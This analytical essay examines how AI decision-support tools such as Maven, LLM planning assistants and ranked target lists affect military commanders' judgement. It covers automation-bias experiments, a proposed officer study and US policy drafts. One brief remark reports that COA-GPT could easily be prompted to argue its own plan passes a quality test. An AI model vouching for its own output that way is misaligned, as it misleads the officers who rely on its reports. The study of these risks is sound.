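Maven shows how widely these roles can spread. Palantir built the system, and Anthropic supplied the language model. According to CSIS, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced computer-vision models for it, and in March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that oversight of the platform move to its chief AI office. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that at least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped develop the version used by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

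Developers can respond to complaints about a model. When soldiers in the corps noticed that changes in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with its developers to improve it. This is a useful way to challenge the model, but it doesn't address whether a particular building should be on tonight's list. The developer usually doesn't know what is on it.

A vendor can object to whole categories of use. During contract talks in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Its objection had serious consequences, but it gave the company no say over individual targets.

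Data owners may know most about the kind of mistake made at Belgrade. Tenet testified that database work was "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated", and that the databases were built to catalogue targets, not places to avoid. An army that buys better targeting software without paying people to keep the no-strike list up to date may find targets faster but still record an embassy at the wrong address.

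The system operator has the role most like the staff officer's. An operator can look at the picture and telephone the data owner, but the headquarters has to grant explicit authority to hold back the nomination, as Hamre said it did for stopping strikes. Otherwise the operator and the developer may each rely on the other to catch the problem.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that 20 people with Maven can do targeting work that once took 2,000 suggests that many possible objectors have disappeared. The claim's wording has become stronger, however. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, had matched the "performance" of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. By July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were writing that the work had "required" 2,000.

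The corps achieved this in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a series that begins with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. The 2024 passage gives no measure of performance and no error rate. Elsewhere Probasco says the general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, which is a reasonable aim for an exercise but doesn't measure how many bad nominations people caught.

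The two headcounts may not cover the same work either. The 20 are the members of one cell and don't include the engineers who built the software or the people elsewhere who supplied its data. The phrase "benefitted from" could include many people in 2003 who also supported other work. The comparison is good evidence that the corps needed far fewer people to run its process, but not that a hundredth of the staff would be enough to run a war with the same care.

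Not all 2,000 people were realistically in a position to object. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that held for all 2,000, their analysis amounted to the full-time work of 60 people. Twenty people who did nothing but analyse would do only a third as much, but that gap is much smaller than the difference in headcount.

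But the officer who doubted the Belgrade target did so because he happened to remember something, not because he was assigned to analyse it. Suppose each person who sees a nomination has a one in 1,000 chance of knowing a fact that contradicts it. If 2,000 people see it, the chance that at least one of them knows such a fact is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. With 20 people it is about 2 percent. The real difference would be smaller, because a large staff never shows everyone every target. Still, cutting posts removes knowledge that people happen to have outside their job descriptions.

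A smaller team may still object more effectively. At Belgrade, many people knew where the embassy was, but none of them saw the nomination, and the one officer with doubts was telephoning strangers in another country. In a room of 20, he could have walked over to the officer with the target folder and pointed at the map. With fewer layers of review, people also have less reason to assume that somebody else has checked. And if the software has put the satellite picture, the no-strike list and the age of each record on one screen, an officer can back up a doubt within minutes.

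The software could also restore a wider group of reviewers. Maven can already control what each user sees by role and clearance. It could send a target nomination in Belgrade to every cleared person who had served there, so that they could say whether they recognised the building. That would give a small cell the local knowledge of a much larger staff, but only if somebody chose to build the feature and wait for the answers.

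Whether small teams keep these advantages depends on how much work they get. Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. A team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If an analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer all have to review it, each gets 24 seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves warn that such systems risk reducing cross-checking and creating pressure to cut the people needed for complex judgements. They also argue that faster processes rarely bring much improvement unless armies adapt validation and oversight.

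An army could test the reply in exercises like Scarlet Dragon by putting a mislabeled embassy on the target list. It could then see how often 20 people using the software catch the error, how often a larger staff does, and whether anyone who raises a doubt can get the strike stopped in time.

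## What do experiments show about people choosing from machine-made options?

On 18 July 2025, officers on a course at the US Army War College played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a planning assistant from Scale AI that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first because of their experience with earlier games, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Its first plan looked sound but didn't account for the limits on their resources. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into play, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

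Wilcox and Metcalf see two biases here. In anchoring, the first option or figure people see draws their later judgement towards it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The player's remark is a fairly clear case of automation bias, since the team had already found the fault. The evidence for anchoring is weaker, because nobody knows where the team would have started without Donovan. Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

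But in a second exercise that month, student strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They ended up with a policy far less aggressive than the one Donovan had first recommended, so people don't always stay close to a machine's first suggestion.

Neither exercise can show whether software frames options the way a staff does. If an experienced operations officer had handed the Pacific team the same flawed plan, the players might have taken just as long to find the fault, and one of them might have said that the officer thought it was okay. Testing the argument from staff practice requires giving people the same options from a machine and from human advisers, which most experiments with planning software don't do.

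### Two trials of planning assistants

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) compared the same people working with and without an AI assistant. The assistant suggested the next step and answered typed questions. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, guarded a site in the company's simulator, GESI. They could send out a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They faced five threats, one at a time, in the easy rounds and fourteen, some at the same time, in the hard rounds.

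In the hard rounds, the players investigated 84 percent of the threats when working alone and 67 percent with the assistant, a drop of about two threats out of fourteen. They resolved about the same share either way, 42 percent alone and 41 percent with the assistant. An eye tracker showed that they spent roughly a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, although they asked it only about one substantial question per round.

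The researchers judged most of the assistant's suggestions credible. But when someone asked whether more armed units were available, it said yes, although there was only one.

The players seem to have done worse because reading distracted them, not because they trusted bad advice. Even an option that a commander rejects takes time to consider. A human assistant would have distracted them too, but could have spoken while they watched the map, and might have kept quiet when they were busy. The trial had no human assistant, so it can't show how much of the drop in performance came from the software and how much from having any adviser. It is also weak evidence about what good software would do for trained officers, because the task was simple, the players were beginners and the assistant had no information about where the units were.

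In the 2024–25 school year, a few student officers in each of four planning exercises at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College could use a language model. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that they used it mostly at the start, during mission analysis, and much less when the team was developing and comparing courses of action. The students often asked one another instead of using the model.

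Students also used the model more outside their own specialty. An artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when his role in the exercise was logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, those who consulted it often found its answers redundant.

This evidence comes from surveys and the vendor's usage data. There was no controlled comparison, and nobody counted how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. But it suggests a risk that a study of experts would miss. The artillery officer used the model for logistics because he didn't know much about the subject, so he would also have trouble spotting its mistakes. In a full headquarters he would ask the logistics officer, who could tell him if the fuel figures were wrong.

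### What pilots did with a suggested route

The most informative study of how a machine's suggestion changes a person's planning is *Design of a System for Cooperative Problem-Solving En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). In it, thirty airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying rerouted flights around bad weather. Ten sketched their own routes, and the computer worked out the fuel and time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for a route. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, though they could still use the other tools.

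The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed so that the program would suggest a risky route. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested flying east between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose this path, compared with three of the ten who could ask the program for a route and four of the ten who got the suggestion automatically.

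People still cite this result as a warning about automation, but it involved few pilots. If the suggestion had no effect, a gap as wide as one pilot against four would still occur by chance about 30 percent of the time.

The first flight gives firmer evidence that the computer influenced pilots' choices, although the route it suggested was reasonable. Eighteen of the twenty pilots who could get a route from the computer took the one it suggested, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch their own. Four of those ten worked out detailed routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the other twenty did.

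On the second flight, pilots chose better with the computer's help. Four of the ten sketchers flew into headwinds that added about eight minutes to their flights and 3 percent to their fuel use, and three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. Of the twenty pilots who had the computer's help, only one failed to take the better side.

Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation for the bad choices. On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots who got an automatic suggestion worked out an alternative in detail, so they weren't simply accepting the first answer. Several looked at a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route without comparing the two overall. On the first flight, pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg on a close-up map, where they could see how near the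 storm was and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Pilots given a finished route mostly checked it on a map of the whole country.

The same could happen to the colonel planning to take the bridge. If she traces the infantry's path to the ford herself, she has to look at the far bank, but if she gets a complete plan on a large map, she may check only that the arrows reach the bridge.

But a staff also gives her complete plans. The study had no group of pilots who got the eastern route from a human dispatcher (an airline employee who helps plan flights), so the cause may be that the pilots received a finished plan, rather than that a machine made it. If so, the result would support the premise that software frames options as a staff does. It would also give reason to doubt that commanders weigh their staffs' plans as fully as the argument assumes.

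### The same advice from a person

A few experiments do vary who gives the advice. In the largest, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then got advice and could change their answer. The advice was worded the same whether it came from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm". The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

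People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The human adviser persuaded more people than the AI when the adviser was well tested, but fewer when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained analyst. The estimated chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those who knew most.

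The results reversed with one phrase about testing, so they give no simple answer to whether people defer more to machines. The task was also very different from a commander's. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Because the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice would be right, even the "extensively tested" adviser was presumably wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. The experiment shows whose advice people take when they have little idea of the answer, but a colonel weighing a river crossing has much more information.

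In a May 2025 follow-up, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. The cadets switched about as often after an AI's advice as after a human's (65 times for every 61), a difference well within chance. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training.

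When the AI was wrong and they could have seen the right answer themselves, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with the public's 52 percent. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people who can tell the aircraft apart have less need for advice.

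Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference. This figure is probably too high. It is meant to cover only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 trials equals the number of all the easier rounds in which they got AI advice. If the figure does include all those rounds, many of the supposed rejections came from cadets whose first answer already matched the correct advice, so they had no reason to change it.

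The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real AI targeting system. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would do a lot of harm to civilians. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

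This study is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It includes the comparison that the wargame lacked, and its participants were military personnel. But approving fewer strikes doesn't mean judging them better. It is a mistake to refuse a lawful and necessary strike because software proposed it, and a worse one to approve a strike on a family home because a captain proposed it. Participants also decided whether to approve strikes, rather than choosing among courses of action.

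According to the abstract, the extra detail led to more thoughtful evaluation, and participants may have had more to weigh. But false details can also be persuasive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can make users more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

The finding is hard to reconcile with unnamed Israeli officers' account of approving Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each. Both could be true, because those officers described a wartime routine in which the army had already decided to rely on the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with a bias in the operator. Researchers can't detect that organisational fault with an experiment in which each participant decides freely.

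### Why the results differ

Psychologists have found people favouring algorithms in some experiments and avoiding them in others. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, including mistakes, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

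Differences in what people knew and what they were choosing between explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg's mostly hadn't. Logg and her colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's. In their tests, professionals who made forecasts in American national security work gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made the professionals' estimates less accurate.

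A colonel is more like those professionals than like the public, so she may well start out sceptical. But her scepticism can fade if the system keeps being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. An officer who has seen 200 good nominations in a row can reasonably check the next one less carefully, and if that one is bad, she will probably miss it. Armies can learn little about this from hour-long experiments in which the advice is often wrong.

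The stakes seem to matter too. Survey participants were identifying aircraft, which harms nobody, while the Israeli participants were judging hypothetical strikes that would kill civilians. The Israeli participants trusted the machine least where the harm was greatest. That caution helps if the machine is wrong, but rejecting a correct answer can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft and that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

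The results may depend as much on when people see the advice as on anything else. Horowitz and Kahn's participants committed to an answer before they heard any advice, and they kept it more than three times in four. The Army War College team asked for a plan before developing its own, and the last group of pilots saw the computer's route before they had planned anything. People who already have an answer can compare the advice with it, while those who start from the machine's plan have to think of an alternative themselves. The pilots' results suggest that they often look less hard for one. No study here varied only the order, so this is an inference from very different tasks. It is consistent with the argument for having the commander make her own plan and letting the software look for faults in it.

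None of this research deals well with options that people never see. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends from a commander who sees only one "best" target. Almost every experiment on advice concerns the first commander. The second may show no automation bias, because she has no other target to compare with the recommended one.

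### An experiment that would test the comparison

No published study seems to have given commanders the same courses of action from a staff and from software, with faults planted in some of them. The Air Force's DASH trials evaluated the options but not how people chose among them, and the Swedish trial of single-option planning compared planning methods rather than sources of options. An army could run this experiment at its staff colleges.

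The experiment would need about 400 officers with enough experience to command a battalion. Each would get forty problems like the one at the bridge, with a commander's guidance, a map, a folder of intelligence and three courses of action, one of them recommended. In eight of the forty, the recommended plan would have a serious fault that a careful officer could find in the folder, such as needing more helicopters than the brigade has. At least one of the other plans would be sound.

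Researchers would tell half the officers that a brigade staff had prepared the options, and tell the other half that software had. Both groups would see identical plans. Because officers may recognise a machine's prose, staff officers should write half of the plans and software the rest. Each plan should appear equally often under both labels.

Every officer would have twenty minutes for each problem in one half of the set and two minutes for each in the other, with four of the faulty plans in each half. The total time would be a little over seven hours, best spread over two days. Officers could respond in any way a commander can, and repairing a faulty plan would count as rejecting it.

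The researchers would have to measure how often officers reject sound plans as well as faulty ones. Otherwise an officer who distrusts all software and turns everything down would get a perfect score. Suppose the results looked like this (the figures are invented):

| | Staff, 20 minutes | Software, 20 minutes | Staff, 2 minutes | Software, 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans rejected | 70% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
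| Sound plans rejected | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Officers who have twenty minutes miss as many faults in options framed by software as in options framed by a person. With only two minutes, they miss more faults in both, especially in the options framed by software.

extra loss with software = (70 − 30) − (70 − 50) = 20 percentage points

That result would support the argument from staff practice when decisions are slow but count against it when they are fast. If rejections of faulty plans fell to 30 percent under both labels, the problem would be the pace rather than the machine, and armies would have as much reason to worry about hurried staff briefings as about software. If officers rejected 50 percent of the software's faulty plans and 50 percent of its sound ones, they would be suspicious of software but unable to tell its good plans from its bad ones.

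The experiment has to be large because the important result is a difference between two differences. To have a good chance of detecting an extra loss of ten points, the researchers would need roughly 3,000 decisions on faulty plans, and 400 officers making eight each would provide 3,200. Studies the size of the flight-planning experiment, with ten people in a group, could detect only very large effects. The Israeli researchers recruited five times as many people as the 400 needed here, so a sample of this size should be feasible.

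One faulty plan in five is probably more than a commander would see in practice, and frequent faults keep people alert. A longer experiment could have officers use the software for several weeks, with a fault in one plan out of forty, to see whether they check less as they come to trust it.

Changing only the label tests what officers believe about the framer. It doesn't test what happens when they can ask the framer questions, so a second round should let them do so. One group would question an officer who had helped write the plans, and the other would question the software, with the same time limit. Afterwards each participant would explain why the chosen plan was better than the others and what would have changed their mind. Judges would score the answers without knowing whether the participant had questioned the officer or the software. A participant who chose well but could only repeat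 the briefing would score badly.

In a few of the problems, the researchers should remove the best plan before the officers see the options. Some officers will pick the least bad of the three remaining plans. Others will notice the shallow water six kilometres upstream on the map and ask why nobody has suggested crossing there. The researchers could then compare how often officers ask that question when the plans come from a staff and when they come from software.

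## Which uses of AI does the precedent cover?

Armies already use planning and targeting software, and few will wait for such an experiment. In the meantime, anyone can check a use of AI against the six conditions that make a choice the commander's own when staff officers have framed the options. The table does this for four uses of software: turning a human plan into orders, offering a planning team three draft plans, ranking hundreds of target nominations a day, and presenting a single strike recommendation with a countdown.

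| Condition | Plan into orders | Three draft plans | Hundreds of ranked targets | One strike with a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander sets purpose and criteria | Yes | Yes, if the team gives the software her guidance | Partly, because the model learned some of its criteria | Only if she set them beforehand |
| Options really differ | Yes, people worked them out beforehand | Sometimes | Each entry is a yes or a no | Yes, if refusing is a real option |
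| Time to weigh them | More than before | Usually | A few minutes each at most | Seconds |
| She can question the framers | Yes | Yes, once officers have worked through the drafts | Rarely | No |
| She can amend or refuse | Yes | Yes | She can refuse any entry | She can refuse, if silence means no |
| Framers answer for their work and others can object | Yes | Yes, if officers adopt the plans | Barely | No |
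| **Does the precedent cover it?** | **Yes** | **Yes, if the team makes the plans its own** | **Not at that pace** | **No** |
| Reason | People framed the choice before the software started | Officers stand between the software and the commander | Nobody can examine or vouch for most entries | She has no time to question or test anything |

A "no" doesn't make a use unlawful or unwise. It means that its defenders need a different argument.

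### From a spoken plan to a written order

In 2026, three captains wrote for the Modern War Institute about an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where they served on the staff of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a complex defence for twenty minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added details, and a transcription tool recorded everything. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order, in the format the Army requires. The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours, and still left its battalions two-thirds of the available time.

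The staff did not use AI to develop courses of action, set the commander's intent, accept risk, authorise fires or sign orders. The plans officer worked out the concepts by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. If the colonel's staff worked this way, she and her officers would have chosen the ford before the software wrote anything, and anyone who wanted to know why the infantry went that way could ask them.

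The staff found serious errors in the drafts, including wrong unit designations, reversed phase lines (lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate movement) and invented names for control measures that weren't in the original order. Some calculations of how long a movement would take were off by thirty to sixty minutes. An error that size could make the tanks start their feint at the bridge long before the infantry reached the ford. The plan would be the colonel's, but the mistake would have come from the software. The captains credit their section chiefs, who refused to treat the software's output as checked.

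The captains are reporting on their own unit, and they don compare it with a brigade that planned without AI. They don't count the errors, and they can list only those that somebody noticed. They call the decision to keep AI out of developing courses of action their most important finding, but they never tried using AI for that task, so the exercise can't show that it would have gone badly.

Another of the brigade's uses is harder to classify. An AI tool read the division's order and listed the stated and implied tasks, limits and deadlines, which helped the brigade send a complete warning order within an hour. Listing the tasks is part of framing the problem. An officer can easily strike a wrong task from the list, but is much less likely to notice a missing one without reading the division's order. The precedent covers this use if somebody still reads the order.

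### Three drafts for a planning team

When a planning team uses software to draft plans, officers can discard, merge or wargame the drafts before the colonel sees anything. By then they should be able to explain why a plan has the infantry cross upstream and what they left out. If the operations officer could defend the plan without the software, the colonel is choosing among her staff's options, even if software helped draft them. But if the team has only tidied the slides, it has done little to frame her options.

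The three drafts may also be versions of one attack, especially if they all come from the same model. The team itself has to apply the staff's usual test of whether the options are distinguishable, because COA-GPT showed how easily a program can be prompted to generate an argument that its own plan passes.

Draft plans also mix claims that officers can check with claims that nobody can. A plan may estimate how long a column needs to reach a ford, which depends largely on distance and ground, and also predict that the defenders will fall for a feint, which depends on people. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about what people will do. It cites research which found that few tactical or operational models that predict human behavior have ever been adequately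 validated.

This matters if the software estimates each plan's chance of success, which Probasco and colleagues list as a proposed use of such tools. Suppose it gives the ford 70 percent and the road 55. The difference may have no tested basis, yet it could decide the colonel's choice. The team could leave the percentages off the slide and brief the assumptions instead.

Probasco and colleagues also worry about all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, draft plans and send commands to a drone through the same chat window. Users are likely to give such a tool tasks its developers didn't test. A planning team that trusts it with fuel tables might start asking it what the enemy commander will do.

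### Ranked lists and countdowns

A commander can cross out any entry on a ranked list, but with hundreds of nominations a day she can't question anyone about most of them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another as they work. He says it is almost impossible, by contrast, to understand how an AI system reached a decision. He overstates the difficulty, since rerunning the system with one fact changed can reveal a good deal. But a rerun doesn't replace the people who might have objected, and nobody has time to rerun hundreds of entries.

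The effect of a countdown depends largely on what happens when time runs out. If the strike goes ahead unless the commander stops it, running out of time counts as approval, and she may have decided nothing at all. It is safer for the recommendation to lapse, so that running out of time counts as refusal. Even then, she can only accept or reject the software's description of the target, which puts her closer to the air-defence operators in Bode's research than to a colonel given two plans.

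A commander who has already done the thinking is in a better position. Suppose the colonel spent the previous evening studying one stretch of road, and decided to attack any rocket launcher that stopped there if nobody was living in the two houses beside it. The judgement is hers because she did that work beforehand, and when the alert comes she only has to confirm that there is a launcher and that the houses are empty.

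### Five changes and what they cost

The colonel could bring the ranked list closer to staff practice by stating her criteria before the software produces anything. She might put guns that cover the ford first, reserve any target near an occupied house for her own decision, and set the minimum score for a detection. This restores her control over purpose and criteria. CSET similarly recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use such a system, and prepare them to adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change.

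This takes some of the colonel's time, plus the work of somebody who can translate her wishes into settings. CSET's recommendation is advice, not a test result, but a study by Pulipaka and colleagues supports it indirectly. In that study, a standing instruction to put accuracy first sharply reduced one model's slanted answers. Written priorities can therefore change what a model does, but they don't guarantee that a targeting model will rank an orchard as the colonel would.

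People can also form their own plan before they see the machine's. The colonel then has an alternative that didn't come from the software, which helps ensure that her options really differ and gives her questions to ask. The best evidence is the flight-planning study, in which only pilots who sketched their own routes explored both sides of a storm. Some of them did worse on another flight, so planners should still look at the machine's answer afterwards. Planning first need not be slow, since the Swedish groups that worked from a single plan finished sooner than those that followed the standard process.

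For targets, the equivalent is an analyst who judges the picture before seeing the software's label. Doing this for every entry would take far too long, but a headquarters with 300 nominations a day could do it for a random thirty. At seven minutes each, that would take one analyst three and a half hours. If analysts doubt six of those thirty but almost none of the entries that arrive with a label, they are probably relying on the labels for much of their judgment.

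Checking a sample of the rejected candidates restores some of the commander's ability to ask what the framer left out. Checking fifty of the 900 rejects in the earlier example gives only rough assurance. To be 95 percent confident that the software wrongly excluded fewer than 1 percent of the 900, officers would have to examine about 255 at random and find no errors, which would take one officer thirty hours. This estimate is reliable as long as the officers can recognise a bad exclusion. The sample can't include guns that the software never detected, because they aren't among the 900. To find those, somebody has to watch some of the original video.

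Capping the number of nominations gives reviewers back time to examine each one, but it leaves some real targets unattacked. It also gives the software's ranking more influence. If three reviewers can handle 300 nominations a day and the software finds 900 candidates, it drops 600 before anyone sees them. A headquarters that caps its list therefore has more reason to check a sample of the rejects.

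A cap is certain to give reviewers more time, but they may not use it well. Some pilots in the flight-planning study worked out an alternative to the computer's risky route and took the risky one anyway.

Finally, a named officer can adopt each nomination and answer for it. The officer might write and sign two lines in their own words, stating what the target is and how old the newest evidence is. The colonel can then question that officer, who has something to lose by being careless. The captains at Fort Polk recommend something similar, a named validator for each type of staff product. Without one, an error can go unnoticed, as in the Belgrade bombing, where Tenet thought everyone involved had assumed that somebody else would check. Each account covers a single case, and neither shows how often a signature would have changed the result.

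Adoption takes officers' time and can go wrong in two ways. Officers with too many nominations may sign ones they haven't examined, which gives the army somebody to blame without making the choice of targets any safer. Others may refuse sound targets to protect themselves. The examinations CSET proposes for operators in lethal work might reduce both problems. CSET also recommends a "responsible AI officer" in each unit to record faults and mishaps. Those records would help an army learn about its software, but the officer wouldn't vouch for any particular nomination.

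With all five changes, a ranked list could come fairly close to the work of the colonel's intelligence staff. She would see a limited number of targets, chosen by her criteria, each with an officer who could explain it. If the list were still too long for her to judge herself, she would set the policy and her officers would make many of the individual decisions. The changes do much less for a strike with a countdown, because nearly all of them, apart from criteria set in advance, need time that the countdown removes.

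### Building the commander's intent into the software

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026), researchers at the US National Defense University, propose building the commander's intent and limits into the software from the start instead of relying on a final human choice for control. They argue that approval at the end comes too late and approval at every step is too slow.

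Their article in Breaking Defense borrows its mathematics from signal processing. It treats a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), where f stands for how quickly each part of the behaviour changes. Low frequencies represent things that should stay fixed, such as the purpose of the mission and the limits of policy. High frequencies represent quick responses to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, and applying it gives the system's actual behaviour, S(f). If applying the function means multiplying, as in an audio equaliser, then

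S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

At the bridge, the order to leave the bridge standing might have a weight of 1 and so apply in full. The software's tendency to chase each newly detected vehicle might have a weight of 0.3, so that it doesn't pull the force away from the crossing. Annett and Giordano also plan to use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A risk to civilians could be "high" to a degree of 0.7, and the system would tighten its limits in proportion, rather than only after the risk crossed a threshold.

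The idea is still at an early stage. The article reports no trial and does not explain how to turn a commander's intent into a weight, and the equation means little until someone can do that. The article also defines S(f) in the text as the system's realised behaviour but labels it "supervisory constraints" in the diagram.

Annett and Giordano's scheme differs from the staff model in when the commander exercises her judgement. In a headquarters, seeing the staff's plans often changes the colonel's mind about what she wants, as when she decides to combine the feint with the ford. Under the scheme, she makes her judgements at the beginning, and the system then acts within them. Annett and Giordano write that authority shifts from deciding in real time to designing and calibrating the environment in which decisions happen. The scheme could therefore meet the condition on purpose and criteria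 better than many staffs do, while dropping the requirement that she choose among options.

The colonel's orders to her battalion commanders are a closer precedent. She tells them what to achieve and what to avoid, and they make decisions she never sees. But a battalion commander ordered to protect the bridge "above all else" knows that this doesn't permit shelling a hospital, and can telephone her if in doubt. In software, somebody has to settle such questions in advance. If an engineer settles them and the colonel can't read the weights, some of the intent attributed to her is the engineer's.

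Limits built into the software also depend on the accuracy of its data. Bloomberg's sources say military records labelled the school at Minab a Revolutionary Guard facility. If so, a rule against striking schools would probably not have protected it, because the software would have applied the rule correctly to a false record.

Annett and Giordano are right that approval at the end can come too late, and for some weapons, such as a ship's anti-missile gun, limits set in advance may be the only human control available. In slower operations, an army can build the colonel's limits into the software and still have her officers examine what it proposes.

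### What official policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, people who authorise or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and comply with the law of war.

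The 2023 directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. It therefore seems not to cover software that writes orders, drafts plans or ranks targets for an officer, since that software doesn't fire anything. A strike recommendation with a countdown may be covered if the software is part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that links finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

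In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this includes AI used for operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations, so the guidelines would cover most, and perhaps all, of the uses in the table. Clark called it a "big change".

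The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more detailed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would require ways for people to supervise and stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses. Those records could help a commander question a nomination, and a way to stop the system supports her power to refuse. But none of the provisions Liang lists would guarantee her time to decide or options that differ from one another. The draft also includes the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", but a commander can have that responsibility even for an order she signed without reading.

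Press accounts differ on what the Senate draft's central ban covers. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a ban on using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, while Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to apply lethal force without such judgement. The ban would cover three draft plans for the bridge if NOTUS's description is right, but probably not if Bloomberg Law's is. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

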